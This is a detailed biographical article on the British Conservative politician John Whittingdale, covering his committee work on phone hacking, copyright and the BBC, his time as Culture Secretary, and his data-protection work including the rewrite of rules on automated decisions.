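# John Whittingdale: political adviser, Culture Secretary and data minister

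## Adviser, MP and committee chair, 1982 to 2015

Sir John Whittingdale (born 1959) is a British Conservative politician who has represented the Maldon area of Essex in the House of Commons since 1992. He has worked on media policy for much of that time, as his party's culture spokesman in opposition, as chair of the Commons culture and media committee for ten years, and as Culture Secretary from May 2015 to July 2016. He later served twice as the minister responsible for data, from February 2020 to September 2021 and from May to December 2023, according to the government's biography page, *The Rt Hon Sir John Whittingdale OBE MP*. In these posts he took part in decisions about press regulation, BBC funding, and what companies may do with personal data, including when software may make decisions about people. Out of office, he has joined the dispute over whether AI developers may train their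 systems on copyright works without permission. The committee he chaired had already opposed wider exceptions to copyright in 2013.

A Secretary of State heads a government department and normally sits in the Cabinet. A Minister of State ranks below and runs part of the department's work. Ministers may appoint special advisers, who give them political help that neutral civil servants cannot. In opposition, a party gives each of its shadow ministers a department to follow and criticise. Select committees are made up of MPs from several parties. Each committee examines one department's spending, administration and policy, takes evidence from witnesses and publishes reports. The government replies to the reports but need not act on them, and a committee cannot make law.

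### Thatcher's office and the opposition front bench

Whittingdale read economics at University College London and in 1982 became head of the political section of the Conservative Research Department, which briefs the party's politicians. From 1984 to 1987 he was special adviser to three successive Trade and Industry Secretaries, Norman Tebbit, Leon Brittan and Paul Channon. After a spell working on privatisations abroad at the bank N M Rothschild, he became Political Secretary to the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, in January 1988 (Mace Magazine's profile, *Mr John Whittingdale*, gives 1989). He continued to work for her after she resigned in 1990, until he entered Parliament himself.

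He won South Colchester and Maldon at the 1992 election with a majority of 21,821. Boundary changes turned the seat into Maldon and East Chelmsford in 1997 and Maldon in 2010. He has held it throughout, though his majority fell to 6,906 in 2024.

His first government job was as parliamentary private secretary, an unpaid ministerial aide, to the education minister Eric Forth. Such aides must vote with the government. In 1996, when Parliament was rewriting the rules on media ownership, Whittingdale voted for an amendment that the government opposed, and resigned. The amendment would have let newspaper groups with more than 20% of the national market buy an ITV company, one of the regional businesses that then made up Britain's main commercial television network.

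After the Conservatives lost power in 1997, he was an opposition whip, a Treasury spokesman and, from 1999, aide to the party leader. He was Shadow Trade and Industry Secretary in 2001–02 and then Shadow Culture Secretary twice, from July 2002 to November 2003 and from June 2004 to May 2005, with a period on the environment brief in between. On 14 July 2005 he became chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee.

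### The phone-hacking inquiries

In January 2007 a court jailed Clive Goodman, royal editor of the Sunday tabloid the *News of the World*, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator paid by the paper, for intercepting voicemail messages. The paper belonged to News International, the British newspaper arm of Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation. Whittingdale's committee was about to examine press self-regulation, and he asked Les Hinton, News International's executive chairman, whether he was convinced that only Goodman had known about the interceptions. Hinton said he believed so. In *Privilege*, a speech to the Commons in May 2012, Whittingdale recalled that members had no evidence to the contrary and had to accept the assurance, but were uneasy about it. Mulcaire's other victims included a model, a publicist and a football union leader, none of them obviously connected to the royal family.

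In July 2009 the *Guardian* reported that the company had paid more than £1 million to settle privacy claims by the football union leader, Gordon Taylor, and two other people. The committee, already well into a wider inquiry on libel and privacy, reopened its hearings. Nick Davies, who wrote the story, brought documents. One was a contract of February 2005 in which an executive at the *News of the World* promised Mulcaire, under a false name, at least £7,000 for a story about Taylor. Another was an email of June 2005 in which a reporter sent Mulcaire a transcript of 35 voicemail messages and said it was for "Neville". The paper employed only one Neville, its chief reporter Neville Thurlbeck, who denied having seen it. Nothing connected Goodman with the Taylor story, so the claim that he had acted alone was already doubtful.

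The House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee published its findings in *Press standards, privacy and libel* (2010). Members thought it "inconceivable" that nobody else at the paper had known. They complained of "collective amnesia" among its witnesses, judged its internal inquiries far from rigorous, and suspected that its payments to Goodman and Mulcaire after their convictions had bought their silence. They also criticised the police and the Press Complaints Commission, the industry's own regulator, for leaving Goodman as the sole scapegoat. They wrote that they had seen no evidence that Andy Coulson, the editor at the time of the hacking, knew about it. In 2014 a jury with much more evidence than the committee had convicted Coulson of conspiring to intercept voicemails.

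The same report's proposals on press law were more favourable to newspapers. The committee wanted to cut the legal costs of defending libel claims, arguing that a publisher in the right should not have to settle because a defence is too expensive. It rejected both a new privacy statute and a legal duty to warn people before publishing stories about them. It wanted to keep self-regulation, but with a regulator that could fine newspapers and, in the worst cases, suspend printing for one issue. It suggested that the government consider reserving any savings on libel costs for newspapers that joined the self-regulatory system, to encourage them to take part.

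The committee had not questioned Rebekah Brooks, a former editor of the *News of the World* who had become News International's chief executive. She declined to appear, and members wrote that they had decided against compelling her to avoid delaying the report further. In September 2010 Adam Price, a former Plaid Cymru MP who had sat on the committee, gave a different explanation. He told Channel 4 News that a senior Conservative member, whom he did not name, had warned him that the company would go after members' private lives if they summoned Brooks. Adrian Sanders, a Liberal Democrat member, told the programme that Whittingdale had made "some sort of allusion" to what could happen. In 2011 the political blog Left Foot Forward quoted another interview, with the BBC's *Newsnight*, in which Price said the chair had told members to think very carefully because of the possible personal consequences.

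Whittingdale denied that the committee had backed off. He told Channel 4 News that he did recall a conversation with Price in which the repercussions for members' personal lives came up. It had no bearing, he said, on his own decision to oppose the use of force of law, and he had no reason to think that News International would target anyone. According to BBC News' *MPs 'held back' on inquiry into phone-hacking*, he said that the committee had left Brooks alone because she was not working at the *News of the World* at the relevant time. So there was a conversation, and the dispute is over whether it amounted to a warning from the chair and whether it changed anybody's mind. No document settles that. His stated reason for not pursuing Brooks did look weaker by July 2011, when the *Guardian* reported that the paper had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a schoolgirl murdered in 2002, because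 Brooks was the editor that year. (A jury cleared Brooks of all charges in 2014.)

The Dowler story brought the committee back to the subject. James Murdoch, Rupert's son and the head of News Corporation in Europe and Asia, closed the *News of the World* and said that Parliament had received false statements. UK Parliament's *Committee calls Rupert Murdoch, James Murdoch and Rebekah Brooks* (2011) reports that on 12 July Whittingdale called this "a very serious matter" and asked all three to appear the following week. Brooks accepted. Rupert Murdoch said he could not attend, and James offered 10 August at the earliest. The committee then formally summoned both Murdochs for 19 July (UK Parliament, *Commons summons News International executives*, 2011). Committees rarely used this power, and Shackle's *Rebekah Brooks will appear before MPs* (2011) pointed out that it might not apply to the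 Murdochs, who were US citizens. Whittingdale sent the Deputy Serjeant at Arms, a Commons official, to the company's London headquarters with the papers. He told reporters that a refusal would put Parliament in "uncharted territory" (JOE.ie, 2011), but both men attended.

Two days before the hearing, The Independent's *Revealed* set out the chair's links with the company. He had known Hinton for about ten years and had dined once or twice with Brooks, and in 2007 he had obtained £3,000 for his local cricket club from Sky, a broadcaster Murdoch part-owned. The newspaper did not suggest impropriety, and reported that he had turned down an invitation to Hinton's wedding reception because of the inquiry. Whittingdale replied that nobody could do his job for six years without having such people as acquaintances.

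The committee published its second hacking report on 1 May 2012, and its members split over one paragraph. It said, roughly, that if Rupert Murdoch had not taken steps to inform himself about the hacking, he had turned a blind eye and so was "not a fit person" to run a major international company. Five Labour members and one Liberal Democrat voted for the paragraph, and four Conservatives voted against. Whittingdale did not vote, because the chair of a select committee votes only to break a tie. *The Tories come to Murdoch's defence* (Eaton, 2012) reported that he had indicated he would probably have sided with the Conservatives. One of the four, Philip Davies, called the conclusion "completely ludicrous" and said the committee had seen no evidence for it. Labour's Tom Watson held Murdoch more to blame for the hacking than anyone else alive, according to BBC News' *Rupert Murdoch 'not a fit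 person' to lead News Corp*. The Conservatives then refused to endorse the report as a whole.

The quarrel drew attention away from the committee's unanimous finding that Hinton, the paper's former editor Colin Myler and its former legal manager Tom Crone had misled it. The evidence for that finding was much firmer. Victims' lawyers and others had supplied papers that News International had not, including an email in which Crone called the "for Neville" transcript "fatal to our case". He had written it about a year before he played down the transcript to the committee. All three men rejected the accusation or disputed its basis. On 22 May Whittingdale moved the motion that referred the matter to the Commons committee on standards and privileges. The criminal trials delayed the inquiry until 2016, when the standards committee found against Myler and, in part, Crone. The remaining allegations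 against Crone, and those against Hinton and News International, did not meet its standard of proof, according to the Commons debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2016).

Alongside the hacking inquiry, Whittingdale chaired a joint committee of MPs and peers on privacy and injunctions, the court orders used to stop publication. Its March 2012 report caused substantial disagreement among its members, according to the media law blog Inforrm (2012). The committee recommended that newspapers be required to warn the subjects of private-life stories in advance unless they had compelling reasons not to. It placed this rule in a regulator's code, much as the 2010 report had. It took a firmer line on search engines, recommending that Parliament legislate if Google and similar companies did not take practical steps to limit breaches of court orders.

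### Copyright and the creative industries

Google was again a target in September 2013, when the culture committee published *Supporting the creative economy*. The background was a 2011 review of intellectual property for the government, in which Professor Ian Hargreaves recommended several new copyright exceptions, rules that let people copy a work for a stated purpose without asking its owner. He forecast substantial economic gains from them. Whittingdale's committee was unlikely to welcome this, because it had already held in an earlier report that owners should be able to keep control over the use of their material if they wish. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, excerpts that report in *New Media and the Creative Industries*.

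The UK Government's *Government Response to CMS Select Committee Report on Supporting the Creative Economy* reproduces the committee's 2013 conclusions word for word. Members thought Hargreaves was wrong about the benefits and that his standard of evidence was low. They suspected an agenda "driven at least partly by technology companies", above all Google, that could irreversibly damage the creative industries. They wanted ministers to consider new exceptions only one at a time, each with a detailed impact assessment and proper parliamentary scrutiny. They also wanted the maximum sentence for serious online copyright theft raised to ten years, and called Google's efforts against pirate sites "derisorily ineffective". In a brief passage on personal data, the committee said it did not regard targeted advertising as the greatest threat to privacy.

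Whittingdale defended the report in a Commons debate in February 2014, where he was more moderate on at least one point. In *Supporting the Creative Economy*, he accepted that it was "nonsense" for the law to forbid people to copy a song they had bought onto another device. He objected to loose drafting and to economic forecasts that left out the risk to industries already worth £71.5 billion a year. He cited music industry figures showing that when people searched for an artist's name together with a word such as "download", 252 of 400 top-ten results led to illegal sites. He backed a sliding scale under which a site would drop off the first page of results after, say, 10,000 complaints, and off the first ten pages after 100,000.

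Ministers did not change their position on the copyright exceptions. They replied that they had run their own consultations and impact assessments, and that nobody had produced compelling evidence of significant costs. The disagreement was mainly about the burden of proof, because the committee wanted hard proof of the benefits before any change and the government would stop only if shown proof of harm. In *Culture Committee copyright report one-sided and simplistic*, the Open Rights Group accused the MPs of reducing the matter to whether one likes the creative industries.

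One of the exceptions then under consideration, which has become more important since, covered text and data mining, the copying of works so that a computer can analyse them. In its impact assessment, the UK Government (2014) chose a narrow version that allowed only non-commercial research by people who already had permission to use the works. Commercial developers still needed a licence, and the argument over AI training later started from that requirement.

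### The future of the BBC

The BBC operates under a royal charter, and the one then in force ran to the end of 2016. It was funded mainly by the licence fee, then £145.50 a year, which every household that watched or recorded live television had to pay or risk prosecution. In *Future of the BBC*, published on 26 February 2015, the committee concluded that there was no better alternative in the short term, but that the fee had no long-term future in its current form. It preferred to replace the fee with a levy on all households, whether or not they watched, as Germany had done in 2013. It also called the criminal penalty for non-payment an anachronism, but warned that decriminalising non-payment without other measures would increase evasion, according to UK Parliament's *Committee publish Future of the BBC report* (2015). It said that the fee should also cover catch-up viewing until it was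 replaced.

The committee was blunter about governance and wanted to abolish the BBC Trust. The Trust, created in 2007, both oversaw the corporation at the highest level and ruled on complaints against it, an arrangement that almost every witness had criticised. The committee proposed that a single board with a majority of non-executive directors run the BBC. A small new commission would assess the BBC's performance and could withhold money, and the media regulator Ofcom would make the final decision on complaints about accuracy and impartiality. The committee also told the BBC to stop trying to offer "something for everyone" and to do less where commercial broadcasters already did the job well.

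Whittingdale presented the report to the Commons the same day, and Parallel Parliament's *Culture, Media and Sport committee* (2015) records his own views. Three members could not support the final text, each for a different reason. Paul Farrelly of Labour wanted a stronger regulator that would approve the BBC's plans in advance, but Whittingdale thought this risked creating another Trust. Philip Davies wanted viewers to pay by subscription or not at all. Whittingdale had "a lot of sympathy" with that, but most homes lacked the equipment to block non-subscribers, and he thought some programmes of public value would always need public money. When another MP asked about the drawbacks of subscription, he said the BBC had not convinced him that people would pay more and get less. He expected most viewers to choose to keep paying.

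BBC News' *No long-term future for BBC licence fee, MPs say* reports that James Purnell, the BBC's director of strategy, welcomed the recommendation on catch-up viewing and described the household levy as the "more radical" option. The Trust agreed that the BBC needed independent oversight and left the details to the charter negotiations, which were to follow the general election in May. The Conservatives won the election, and on 11 May David Cameron made Whittingdale Culture Secretary, with the charter as his largest task.

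## Culture Secretary, 2015 to 2016: the BBC and the press

The BBC exists legally under a royal charter, which the monarch grants on ministers' advice. The charter sets out what the BBC is for, who runs it and who regulates it. It expires on a fixed date, so a Culture Secretary in office near that date can redesign the BBC without passing an Act of Parliament. When Whittingdale took office, the charter had just over a year and a half left. He also inherited the decision on whether to bring into force a rule on legal costs, which Parliament had passed in 2013 to push newspapers into stricter regulation after the phone-hacking scandal.

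### The BBC charter

The government settled much of the BBC's funding before it consulted the public. On 6 July 2015 Whittingdale told the Commons that the BBC would take over the cost of free television licences for people aged 75 and over. The government had paid for these since 2000, and they now cost more than £600 million a year. The BBC would start to contribute in 2018 and pay the full cost from 2020. In exchange, ministers would let the licence fee rise with inflation, phase out the use of licence-fee money for broadband, and require a licence for catch-up viewing on iPlayer, the BBC's online service. George Osborne, the Chancellor, had negotiated the deal with the BBC in private. The deal meant the BBC had to either fund a benefit that ministers had created or take it away from pensioners itself. In 2020 the BBC restricted free licences to over-75s who receive pension credit, a payment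 for people on low incomes.

The consultation paper followed ten days later. Presenting it in *Culture Secretary statement on the BBC Charter Review*, Whittingdale called the BBC "cherished and admired", but the paper raised basic questions about the broadcaster's size and purpose. It offered three ways to fund the BBC: a reformed licence fee, a levy on every household, or a mixture of licence fee and subscription. About 190,000 members of the public replied, and 80% of respondents said that the BBC served its audiences well or very well. Respondents chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of viewers, but their answers gave a minister little support for drastic change. Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, separately reviewed how the BBC was run.

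Whittingdale published his firm proposals in a white paper on 12 May 2016 and summarised them for MPs in *Culture Secretary statement on the BBC reforms*. The new charter would last eleven years, to the end of 2027, with a check halfway through. The length was meant to keep the next renewal away from the electoral cycle.

He accepted Clementi's recommendations on governance. A single board would replace the BBC Trust and the separate executive, a division he blamed for excessive severance payments to managers and for the failure of the Digital Media Initiative, a costly technology project. Ofcom would become the BBC's external regulator, issuing operating licences with enforceable conditions and assessing whether BBC services harmed competitors. He gave Ofcom this larger role instead of creating the separate commission his committee had suggested.

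The licence fee would stay for the whole charter period. It had been frozen since 2010 but would now rise with inflation until 2021–22, after which ministers would set it every five years. Whittingdale called this a "flat-cash" settlement once the July deal was included. The BBC would receive roughly the same amount of cash each year, more than £18 billion over five years, but inflation would reduce its value.

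He also wanted the BBC to name everyone it paid more than £450,000, which was the director-general's salary at the time, and to show their pay in broad bands. It already published the names and pay of senior managers, but not of presenters and actors. The BBC reserved half of its programme-making for its own staff, and he proposed opening that half to outside producers, except in news and related current affairs. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, would become the BBC's auditor. A £20 million annual fund would pay other broadcasters to make programmes for children and other poorly served audiences.

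BBC supporters had expected worse. Maria Eagle, Labour's shadow Culture Secretary, complained of weeks of briefing to newspapers hostile to the BBC and spoke of the minister's "wilder proposals", according to Parallel Parliament's *BBC Debate* (2016). Another critic in the same exchange predicted that, once people had read the detail, it would prove a "deep, dark day for the BBC" and a "champagne night" for Rupert Murdoch. Whittingdale replied, "That was utterly desperate." He thought his opponent had found nothing in the statement to disagree with and so had assumed that something was hidden. On 8 June Eagle moved a motion that described the white paper as a threat to the BBC's editorial and financial independence and objected to the rewriting of its mission (Parallel Parliament, 2016).

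Concern about the BBC's editorial independence centred on its new board. Whittingdale replied that governments had appointed every member of the Trust and every BBC governor before that, whereas the BBC would now choose a majority of its board. This was true, but the Trust had supervised the BBC from a distance, while the new board would be responsible for its strategy and output, so each government appointee could matter more. To address this, the white paper left editorial decisions with the director-general and had the board consider complaints only after broadcast. The final charter let ministers fill five of the board's fourteen seats.

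The argument about financial independence was harder for him to answer. Regular five-year settlements would make unexpected demands on the BBC's income less likely, but ministers would still set the licence fee. In July 2015 they had shown how quickly they could impose a new cost on the BBC.

By then Whittingdale had moved a long way from his committee's position. Prospect's *Reprieve for the BBC* notes that at the launch of the committee's report in February 2015 he had called the licence fee "regressive, compulsory and expensive to collect" and argued for new arrangements centred on a household levy. Fifteen months later he told MPs that the fee was still the most suitable model, because it was stable and no alternative had clear public support, though he expected it to become less sustainable. He welcomed the BBC's plan to explore subscriptions for additional services and wanted the results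 to inform the next charter review.

His successor, Karen Bradley, completed the charter, which took effect in January 2017. She kept the main structure but lowered the threshold for publishing pay from £450,000 to £150,000, so many more presenters appeared on the list. She also reversed his decision to keep Rona Fairhead, who chaired the Trust, as head of the new board until 2018. Fairhead declined to compete for the post, which went to Clementi. From the back benches, Whittingdale asked Bradley to confirm that the draft was neither "a damp squib" nor "the brainchild of Rupert Murdoch". She agreed, and said the government owed him a great debt for it.

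### Section 40 and the Leveson inquiry

The decision about newspapers went back to July 2011, when David Cameron appointed a judge, Lord Justice Leveson, to inquire into the conduct of the press. Leveson reported in November 2012. He recommended that the industry continue to regulate itself, but through a body independent of editors and owners, with an outside authority to check that it met set standards. The political parties then agreed to create that authority, the Press Recognition Panel, by royal charter. The panel approves regulators and does not handle complaints about newspapers itself.

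Newspapers did not have to join an approved regulator, but the Crime and Courts Act 2013 gave them financial reasons to. One part allowed courts to award exemplary damages, extra sums intended as punishment, against publishers that did not join. Section 40, which covered legal costs in cases such as libel and privacy, mattered more to newspapers because it could cost them money even when they had done nothing wrong.

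Suppose a businessman sues a newspaper for libel, each side spends £100,000 on lawyers, and the newspaper wins. Under the usual English rule the loser pays, so the newspaper would recover most of its £100,000. Under section 40, the newspaper would normally pay both sides' costs, £200,000 in all, if it could reasonably have joined an approved regulator but had not. If it had joined, it would normally not have to pay the businessman's costs even if it lost.

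The reasoning was that approved regulators had to offer cheap arbitration, so a publisher that refused to join one was forcing people into expensive court cases. A judge could depart from the rule if arbitration could not have resolved the dispute, or if applying the rule would be unjust.

Most national newspapers had joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which the industry set up in 2014 and which refused to seek recognition. The newspapers regarded a system based on a charter and a costs penalty as government control of the press.

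In October 2015 Whittingdale told the Society of Editors that he was "not convinced the time is right" to start section 40, which needed a minister's decision to take effect. 5RB, a barristers' chambers specialising in media law, quotes his reasons: the industry was changing and under pressure, the new damages rules were about to start, and he doubted that a further step would bring the changes he wanted. The exemplary damages provisions came into force two weeks later, on 3 November.

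In that speech he said he would like newspapers to come under Leveson's recognition scheme, according to Inforrm's *Law and media round up* (2015), and Impress, a small regulator that was planning to apply, welcomed this. *Government may not enforce plan to make publishers pay both sides’ libel* (Ponsford, 2015) reported that he had not made a final decision and had hinted that it might depend on whether IPSO reformed itself. So he was using the rule, which was not yet in force, as a mild threat. In February 2016 his department gave the same reasons in a written answer and said it was still considering the matter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mass media legal costs* (2016).

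Campaigners for press reform objected that Parliament had voted for section 40 and that a minister was cancelling it by doing nothing. They also argued that without it, newspapers had little reason to join an approved regulator and people without money had no realistic way to challenge newspapers. The Press Recognition Panel later told Parliament that removing the section would abandon most ordinary people to greater risk from "intrusive and harmful press practices".

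The delay had little practical effect during Whittingdale's time in office. The costs penalty could apply only to newspapers that refused to join an approved regulator, and the panel approved none until it recognised Impress in October 2016. He did influence the direction of policy. The government consulted again under Bradley, and the 2017 Conservative manifesto promised repeal. In 2018 her successor, Matt Hancock, cancelled the planned second part of the Leveson inquiry, which would have examined wrongdoing at newspapers and their relations with the police.

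Whittingdale's position hardened after he left the Cabinet. In a Queen's Speech debate in 2022, he called section 40 a "sword of Damocles hanging over a free press", according to the News Media Association's *Whittingdale Welcomes Repeal Of Section 40*. He had not always opposed the principle, since his committee had suggested in 2010 a costs advantage for newspapers that joined a regulator. Section 40 went further by also penalising those that stayed out.

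He was a minister again in November 2023, when the government introduced the bill containing the repeal, but he had left the post before it became law. Section 50 of the *Media Act 2024* repeals section 40. The government's *Annex B S40 Assessment of Impacts* justified the repeal by saying that standards across the industry had risen and that publishers faced new threats to their survival. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2024) and nine other organisations had urged repeal, objecting that section 40 could make publishers pay the legal costs of people who sued them and lost. The panel, which lost its strongest incentive for newspapers to join, complained in the *PRP Annual Recognition Report* (2025) that ministers had rushed the change through just before the general election with the support of Labour, which had reversed its policy.

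Whittingdale has since applied the same argument to social media. In the 2026 debate *Media Green Paper*, he criticised a government proposal to make platforms give more prominence to trusted news providers. He thought it dangerous for a public body to decide which publishers counted as trusted, and equally dangerous to offer prominence only to publishers that accepted a form of regulation the government wanted.

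### The conflict-of-interest dispute

In April 2016 it emerged that several newspapers had known about, but not published, a matter in Whittingdale's private life that predated his time in the Cabinet. Eagle argued that this had exposed him to pressure from an industry whose regulation he was deciding, and called on him to withdraw from decisions arising from the Leveson inquiry. Whittingdale said that the events took place long before his appointment and had never influenced his decisions as Culture Secretary. Cameron supported him, and Whittingdale did not withdraw.

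The Ministerial Code, the government's rules of conduct, required ministers to avoid the appearance of a conflict as well as a real one. Labour therefore did not need to show that a newspaper had put pressure on Whittingdale, and no evidence emerged that one had. He had publicly given his reasons for delay six months before the story broke, and later Conservative ministers, who were not in his position, went further than he had. But section 40 was still undecided in April 2016, and handing that decision to a colleague would have answered the complaint with little effect on his other work.

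### Brexit, dismissal and the BBC's funding since 2016

Whittingdale was one of six Cabinet ministers who campaigned to leave the European Union in the referendum of June 2016. Leave won, and Cameron, who had campaigned to remain, resigned. Theresa May became Prime Minister on 13 July and dismissed Whittingdale the next day. He later supported Leave Means Leave, a campaign for a complete break, and signed a letter urging May to take Britain out of the EU's single market and customs union.

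Whittingdale has become more doubtful about the BBC licence fee but still argues that Britain needs a public broadcaster. Opening a debate in December 2024, he said that the number of licences had fallen by 500,000 in a year (Whittingdale, 2024, *Sir John Whittingdale MP holds Westminster Hall Debate*). He said that Netflix had been in Britain for only a few years when he drew up the charter. Now most people aged 16 to 24 watched no live broadcasts in a given week, and many households that paid for several streaming services saw no reason to pay for a licence as well.

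He prefers subscription as the long-term answer, but he acknowledged in 2015 that many homes relied on Freeview, the free service broadcast from land-based transmitters, which cannot shut out non-payers. That is still the obstacle. Once nearly everyone watches over the internet, the BBC could charge only those who want it. He accepted that this would not work for BBC radio, or for the World Service, whose audiences abroad often could not pay. He suggested that taxes might fund news, regional coverage and other core public service programmes, with subscriptions for entertainment, though he added that it was "too early to say". Tom Rutland, a Labour MP, objected that a subscription service would no longer be universal and would put regional programming at risk.

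Whittingdale opened a second debate on 6 January 2026, after the Labour government had published its own consultation paper on the charter that will replace his. He said that one in eight of those who should pay the licence fee were evading it, and that another 3.6 million had declared they did not need a licence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, put the resulting loss at more than £1.1 billion.

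Whittingdale discussed other ways to fund the BBC. Advertising would take money from commercial broadcasters and, he suspected, bankrupt Channel 4 immediately. The government had ruled out both a household levy and a smaller BBC. He regretted the decision on size, because he wanted to decide what the corporation should do before asking how to pay for it. That left subscription, and he pointed out that the BBC had never run the trial of extra paid services on iPlayer that the last charter had envisaged. He said it was no longer possible to leave matters as they were.

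John McDonnell, a former Labour shadow chancellor, answered that governments had caused much of the problem. He blamed them for a 30% cut in the BBC's funding, citing causes that included below-inflation settlements and the transfer to the BBC of the cost of over-75s' licences, which Whittingdale had announced in July 2015. The two explanations are compatible. Fewer people are paying, as Whittingdale says, and decisions he took part in had left the BBC with less money when that decline began. Subscription would address the first problem but would not by itself replace the lost income, since nobody knows how many households would choose to pay.

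In the later debate on the media consultation paper, Whittingdale backed the government's suggestion of switching off Freeview's transmitters in 2034, provided everyone could get adequate broadband by then. He said the switch-off would remove the biggest obstacle to at least partial subscription. He also warned that costs for commercial radio stations, which share the transmitters, could rise by more than 50% a year.

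Ministers have been considering other solutions, including a proposal to make subscribers to Netflix and similar services pay the licence fee, now £180 a year, even if they watched no live television. More than 600,000 people signed a petition against it (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*), and on 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the government had not decided. The proposal also divided the Cabinet, and the Trump administration objected that it would harm American companies. By 4 December, ministers were again discussing a household levy (Timson, 2026, *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC’s funding fix?*), the option that Whittingdale's committee had preferred in 2015.

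## Data minister, 2020 to 2021 and 2023

In February 2020 Boris Johnson, by then Prime Minister, brought Whittingdale back into government as Minister of State for Media and Data at DCMS. The government's page *Minister of State (Minister for Media and Data)* shows that he also covered gambling, public appointments, the department's legislation and its strategy towards the EU. He left in September 2021 and returned to a similar post for seven months in 2023, when his main task was to take a data protection bill through the Commons.

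### UK GDPR and data adequacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and Britain kept a copy of it after Brexit, known as UK GDPR. It covers personal data, which is information about a living person who can be identified from it, either alone or combined with other information. That person is called the data subject, and the organisation that decides how to use the data is called the controller. A controller needs a lawful reason to use personal data and must tell people what it is doing with it. People can demand a copy of the data it holds about them (a subject access request) and can object to some uses. Stricter rules apply to "special category" data, such as information about health, ethnicity or political opinions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the law.

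Leaving the EU also put the free movement of data at risk. Companies can send personal data to a country outside the EU as freely as within it if the European Commission finds that the country protects such data adequately. This means that the country's safeguards are "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, according to the Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025). Without that finding, companies usually have to add special terms to their contracts. A country need not copy the GDPR to qualify, but a British minister who wanted looser rules had to consider how much change the Commission would accept.

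DCMS published the National Data Strategy in September 2020. It treated data as an economic resource that Britain was underusing, and promised rules that would encourage growth and keep the public's trust. Whittingdale was the minister responsible for data, but the Secretary of State, Oliver Dowden, launched the strategy, and Whittingdale's contribution is hard to separate from the department's.

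The same is true of the adequacy decisions that the Commission adopted in June 2021. Britain's data protection law was still almost the same as the EU's, which helped, although the Commission also examined matters such as British surveillance law. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn points out that the Commission took the unusual step of setting a four-year time limit, after which it would have to review the decisions.

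By then ministers were planning to move away from the EU's rules. On 10 September 2021, days before Whittingdale left office, DCMS published a consultation called *Data: a new direction*. The department proposed less record-keeping for businesses and asked whether to abolish Article 22 of UK GDPR, which limits decisions made entirely by software. A task force of Conservative MPs had recommended abolishing it. The government later chose to rewrite the article instead, and defending the new version became Whittingdale's job.

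### The 2023 portfolio

On 9 May 2023 Whittingdale took over both of Julia Lopez's ministerial posts while she was on maternity leave, which lasted until 20 December. At DCMS he was minister for media, tourism and the creative industries. At DSIT, the new science and technology department, he was Minister for Data and Digital Infrastructure. His duties there covered telecoms, the National Data Strategy, the ICO and Ofcom, according to *Minister of State (Minister for Data and Digital Infrastructure)*.

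Whittingdale's responsibilities did not include AI. Viscount Camrose, a hereditary peer, had become the first Minister for AI and Intellectual Property in March, as CITMA's *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023) reported. Because Camrose sat in the Lords, Paul Scully, the Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy, spoke on AI in the Commons. Scully reported to MPs on the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Both men worked under Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State. Whittingdale still had to deal with AI because his bill rewrote the law on automated decisions and he faced questions about copyright as part of his creative industries brief.

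In October 2023 he represented Britain in Kyoto at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss how to run the internet but make no binding decisions. He wanted the forum to continue after its mandate ran out in 2025 and did not want other bodies to duplicate it. He said that companies and users should have a voice alongside governments, and that developing countries would be more likely to support this arrangement if they saw benefits such as connected schools and online healthcare. He named AI, cybercrime, disinformation and hate speech as challenges in which human rights were "of paramount importance", according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023). He announced no new AI policy there.

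### Clause 11 and the police patrol

The bill Whittingdale inherited was the government's second attempt. Ministers had introduced a first version in July 2022, postponed its main debate when Liz Truss became Conservative leader that September, and withdrawn it in March 2023 in favour of a similar text, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (Woodhouse, 2023). Whittingdale was still a backbencher at the second reading on 17 April, when he welcomed the bill as one of the freedoms that came from leaving the EU (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*, 2023). The committee that examined it in detail began work on 10 May, his second day in the job.

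Clause 11 replaced Article 22, which gave people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions included cases where the person had given explicit consent or a contract made the decision necessary. Clause 11 instead allowed such decisions for any otherwise lawful reason, unless they relied on special category data, but required the controller to provide safeguards.

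Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan and no employee looks at the application. Under Article 22 the lender had to show that one of the exceptions applied. Under clause 11 it could use the software without relying on an exception, as long as it told the applicant about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to review it. In its evidence to the committee, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, the campaign group Open Rights Group objected that this would expose people to automated decisions "against their will". It also objected that ministers could later change the safeguards by regulation.

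On 16 May Stephanie Peacock, who led for Labour, argued that the clause protected too few people. It gave rights to data subjects, but software can use some people's data to make decisions that affect others. One of her examples, from the campaign group Connected by Data, was a police patrol route based on personal data about some people in a neighbourhood. The route also affects residents and visitors whose data the police never used. She proposed calling such people "decision subjects" and giving them the same rights to information, human review and challenge. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2023) reproduces the exchange from Hansard, the official record.

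Whittingdale replied that the law already covered decision subjects. He called them "a sub-group of data subjects", because anyone identifiable from the data an organisation held was a data subject, even if the organisation had not used that person's data to make the decision. Damian Collins, a Conservative, raised the example of "lookalike" advertising, in which a company asks a platform such as Facebook to find people who resemble its existing customers, and asked whether those people had the same rights as the customers. Whittingdale said they did, and widened his definition of a data subject to include anyone affected by a decision that an organisation made using somebody else's data.

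Peacock answered that the residents in her example might not be identifiable. Another Labour member, Chi Onwurah, then asked Whittingdale whether he could imagine a decision subject who was not a data subject. He did not think so, but added that if such a case arose, "obviously it will need to be considered".

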